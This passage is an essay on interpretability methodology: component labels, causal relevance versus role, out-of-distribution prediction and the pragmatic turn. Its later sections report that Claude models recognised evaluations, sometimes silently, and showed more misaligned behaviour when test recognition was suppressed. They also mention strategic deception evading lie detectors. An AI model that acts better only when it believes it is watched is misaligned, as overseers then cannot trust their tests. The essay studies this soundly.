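A label for a component can at least be wrong. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues called one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or piece of a word just before the current one. The head helps the model with sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designs its own experiments on such components. The agent did not consistently find the previous-token pattern. When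 the researchers then tested the head on 150 examples from a large text collection, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

The label still has some basis. In a long passage, a head that attended at random would pick the previous token far less often than this one does, and this head may be more consistent on the task that gave it its name. But even a figure of 100% would show only where the head attends, not how the model chooses between Mary and John.

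Agreement about a label can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The agent's descriptions of components in six tasks matched those of human experts fairly well. But the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. If someone can guess a description from the task alone, a match is little evidence that either party has looked carefully at the component. The researchers suggest testing whether components with the same description are interchangeable, which doesn't depend on experts.

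Lee and colleagues describe a case where the choice of label matters a great deal. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to make the doctor male or female. Suppose it chooses the masculine "el" because a certain neuron is active. Suppose also that every doctor in its training data was a man and every man was a doctor. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is biased, but if it detects men, the model may not be. Both labels fit the training data perfectly, and they become rival theories only when the researcher tries a sentence such as "The doctor is a woman", which should activate a neuron that detects doctors but not one that detects men.

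### Knowing that a component matters and knowing what it does

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Disabling a component can show that it is relevant, but the result may fit several accounts of its role. This was the case when disabling certain transistors stopped a microprocessor from booting Donkey Kong.

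Even a part's relevance is hard to measure, because disturbing it affects the rest of the system. When researchers briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, which makes the region look more important for singing than it is.

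In language models, the error can go the other way, because later components partly make up for a disabled attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and later components add 8 points when it is missing. Disabling the head then lowers the score by only 2 points, so a researcher who used that drop to measure the head's normal contribution would underestimate it by a factor of five.

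Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when the effect of a change should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. When predictions are this specific, compensation can itself be evidence. They cite an experiment in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neural activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have kept the plan by itself, the two might have kept duplicate copies, or each might have needed the other.

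When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. If the plan had depended on uninterrupted activity in one half, it should not have returned after that half was silenced. Together, these results suggest that either half can hold the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other. If the experimenters had silenced only one half and noted only that the mouse could still do the task, the result would have wrongly suggested that this half was not involved in planning.

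Researchers can learn more about a component's role by replacing its content than by deleting it. Swapping Claude's "6 plus 9" feature for "9 plus 9" moved its predicted year by exactly three. We would not expect that shift if the feature only signalled that some addition was happening.

### Claiming no more than the evidence supports

A related fault is to present one kind of evidence as if it were another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about internals with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

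| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce the refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the model's usual mechanism, and whether the change works against new tricks |
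| Counterfactual: for one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe evidence of association in the language of intervention or counterfactuals. They also think counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific change to the activations, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with that change, whereas no one can return a patient to the same state and try a different treatment. The difficulty is real for a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because testing it requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

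A claim can stay within the evidence and still redescribe a behaviour without explaining it. For example, "Researchers can decode refusal from this layer" may be accurate but exclude hardly any theory of why the model refuses. Evidence of association is sometimes enough to favour a theory, though. Steinemann and colleagues only recorded from their monkeys' neurons, but the recordings favoured the theory that decisions form gradually over the theory that they form suddenly, because the two theories predicted different recordings.

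An observation is useful only if it bears on the point in dispute. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, however carefully one does it, but bringing a magnet near them does.

### Predicting what a model will do with new inputs

Researchers can also test an account built from familiar inputs on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "())", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The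 training strings all satisfied both rules or neither, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind.

The researchers then tried 1,000 strings like "())(", on which the rules disagree. Most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. (A few judged these strings by their first bracket alone, a shortcut that they did not use on familiar strings.)

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity on familiar strings could predict which rule it would follow. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far, which breaks the nesting rule, from all other positions. Models with at least one such head usually went on to apply the nesting rule. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and the attention patterns improved predictions even when the researchers already knew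 each model's training settings.

The researchers removed the patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Some heads had consistently attended to the positions that break the nesting rule, and models with these heads became worse at the rule, as expected. Other heads had switched between attending to those positions and avoiding them, depending on how the string ended. Models with these heads unexpectedly became better at the rule, so the heads had interfered with following the rule even though they were a sign that a model followed it.

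Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. An experimenter who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

The team found a milder form of the same split in 79 models that turn statements into questions. "The dog that can swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front will begin with "Can". The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary, but both rules gave the same question for the training sentences. Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which models would handle the harder sentences correctly, yet disabling those heads had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

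Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead used variables that Llama 3 8B was known to compute to predict whether it would answer correctly when an irrelevant detail of a task changed. In one task, the model judges whether an item costs between two given prices, and an earlier study had located the variables in the algorithm it uses. For each new prompt, they copied the state that holds a variable into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm implies, the model had probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so they predicted a correct answer.

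They measured success by the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are results for the price task:

| Method of prediction | Familiar prompts | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Copying the algorithm's variables | 0.907 | 0.856 |

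The probe did best on familiar prompts, but its success depended largely on features that stopped being informative when, for instance, a lira sign replaced the dollar sign. Copying the variables gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 cases (five tasks with two changes to each) and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods.

The advantage depends on knowing a good algorithm for the task. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to algebra, copying the variables scored 0.785, lower than the model's confidence at 0.810. These questions share little beyond their format, so there was not much of an algorithm to check. Huang and colleagues also found states in early layers that strongly affected the answer but barely helped to predict whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its answer is right.

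The two studies seem to disagree about whether a variable's causal role matters for prediction because they compared different things. Huang and colleagues followed one model across many inputs, and a variable that the model uses is a sensible place to look for the source of an error. Li and colleagues compared many models, where even a by-product can reveal which rule a model has learned. Their brackets study comes closer to a dispute between cognitive theories because it compares two named rules. Huang and colleagues showed that an algorithm helped predict errors, but did not compare it with a rival algorithm.

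### Whether Coltheart's demand works as a test

Coltheart wanted researchers to name a possible result that would have counted against their theory. This demand rules out some accounts of networks. If an analysis gives high scores to random networks as well as trained ones, a high score was almost certain from the start. But the demand is not strict enough by itself. The claim about the previous-token head could have failed, and largely did, but it did not test any theory of how models choose between names.

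The other half of his challenge, to name two theories that predict different results, is more useful here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers test each finding against explicit and meaningful alternatives.

In the brackets study, whether finding a telltale head helps decide between theories depends on which theories are being compared. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of models that follow the nesting rule have such heads, compared with 20% of models that follow the counting rule. Finding one then favours nesting by 4 to 1, whatever the head does. Now suppose everyone agrees that the model follows the nesting rule, and the dispute is over whether it uses these heads to do so. Even if the heads are only a by-product of learning the rule, they should still be common in models that follow it, so finding one favours neither theory and merely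 redescribes what both sides already accept. Removing the heads does separate the two theories, and where the heads were hindering the model, the result counts against the theory that they carry out the rule.

Whether an account only redescribes depends on which theories it is compared with. An account that can't help settle a current dispute can become evidence once someone proposes a theory that it contradicts. But researchers who call an account an explanation should be able to say which rival theory it counts against now.

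### True algorithms and useful tools

Lee and colleagues think that interpretation could settle questions that behavioural tests leave open. Two models may give identical answers, one by sound reasoning and the other by a shortcut that will fail later. Unfamiliar inputs would expose the shortcut, but testers may not know which ones to try. In the translation example, a reliable reading of the neuron would reveal bias in a single sentence, whereas a behavioural test needs a set of them. Lee and colleagues accept that many current claims are not good enough for this. An intervention may shift the model's behaviour on one input but not on a similar one, and several features can appear to control the same behaviour.

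Other researchers doubt that finding the true algorithm should be the goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that its interpretability team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Progress had disappointed the team, which listed networks' ability to compensate for damage among the obstacles. The team now measures its work by success on concrete tasks and starts with the simplest method that might work.

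When Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little about the mechanism.

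Google DeepMind uses this to show that partial understanding can be enough. The result also shows that a practical tool can help decide between theories. If Claude would have behaved well whether or not it recognised a test, subtracting the direction should have made little difference. The rise to 8% therefore favours the theory that recognising the tests had improved its behaviour. The main alternative is that the intervention caused the bad behaviour as a side effect, which researchers can test by subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size.

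The pragmatic approach is also compatible with Coltheart's demand. Google DeepMind counts testing a falsifiable prediction as a suitable task. Its team predicted that probes would work better on unfamiliar data if they used features from sparse autoencoders, which are programs that break activations into many features with only a few active at a time. This mostly turned out to be false, so the team gave such methods a lower priority.

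Those who take the pragmatic view give up a reason to expect that a tool will keep working. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can help specify when success on such a task should carry over to new conditions.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. He and others had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. As part of his evidence, he reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers will have far better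 candidates for the parts of an algorithm, but a neuron that is easy to name will still need the kind of test that the doctor neuron needed.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to the pragmatic view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less.

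The new priorities still include the question of how a model arrived at what it did. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator may want to know, for example, whether a model misread an instruction or understood and ignored it. These are two cognitive theories of a single action, and choosing between them does not require a complete account of the network.

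*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description could still be wrong about what the model is doing. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods, which could have contradicted the descriptions but supported them.
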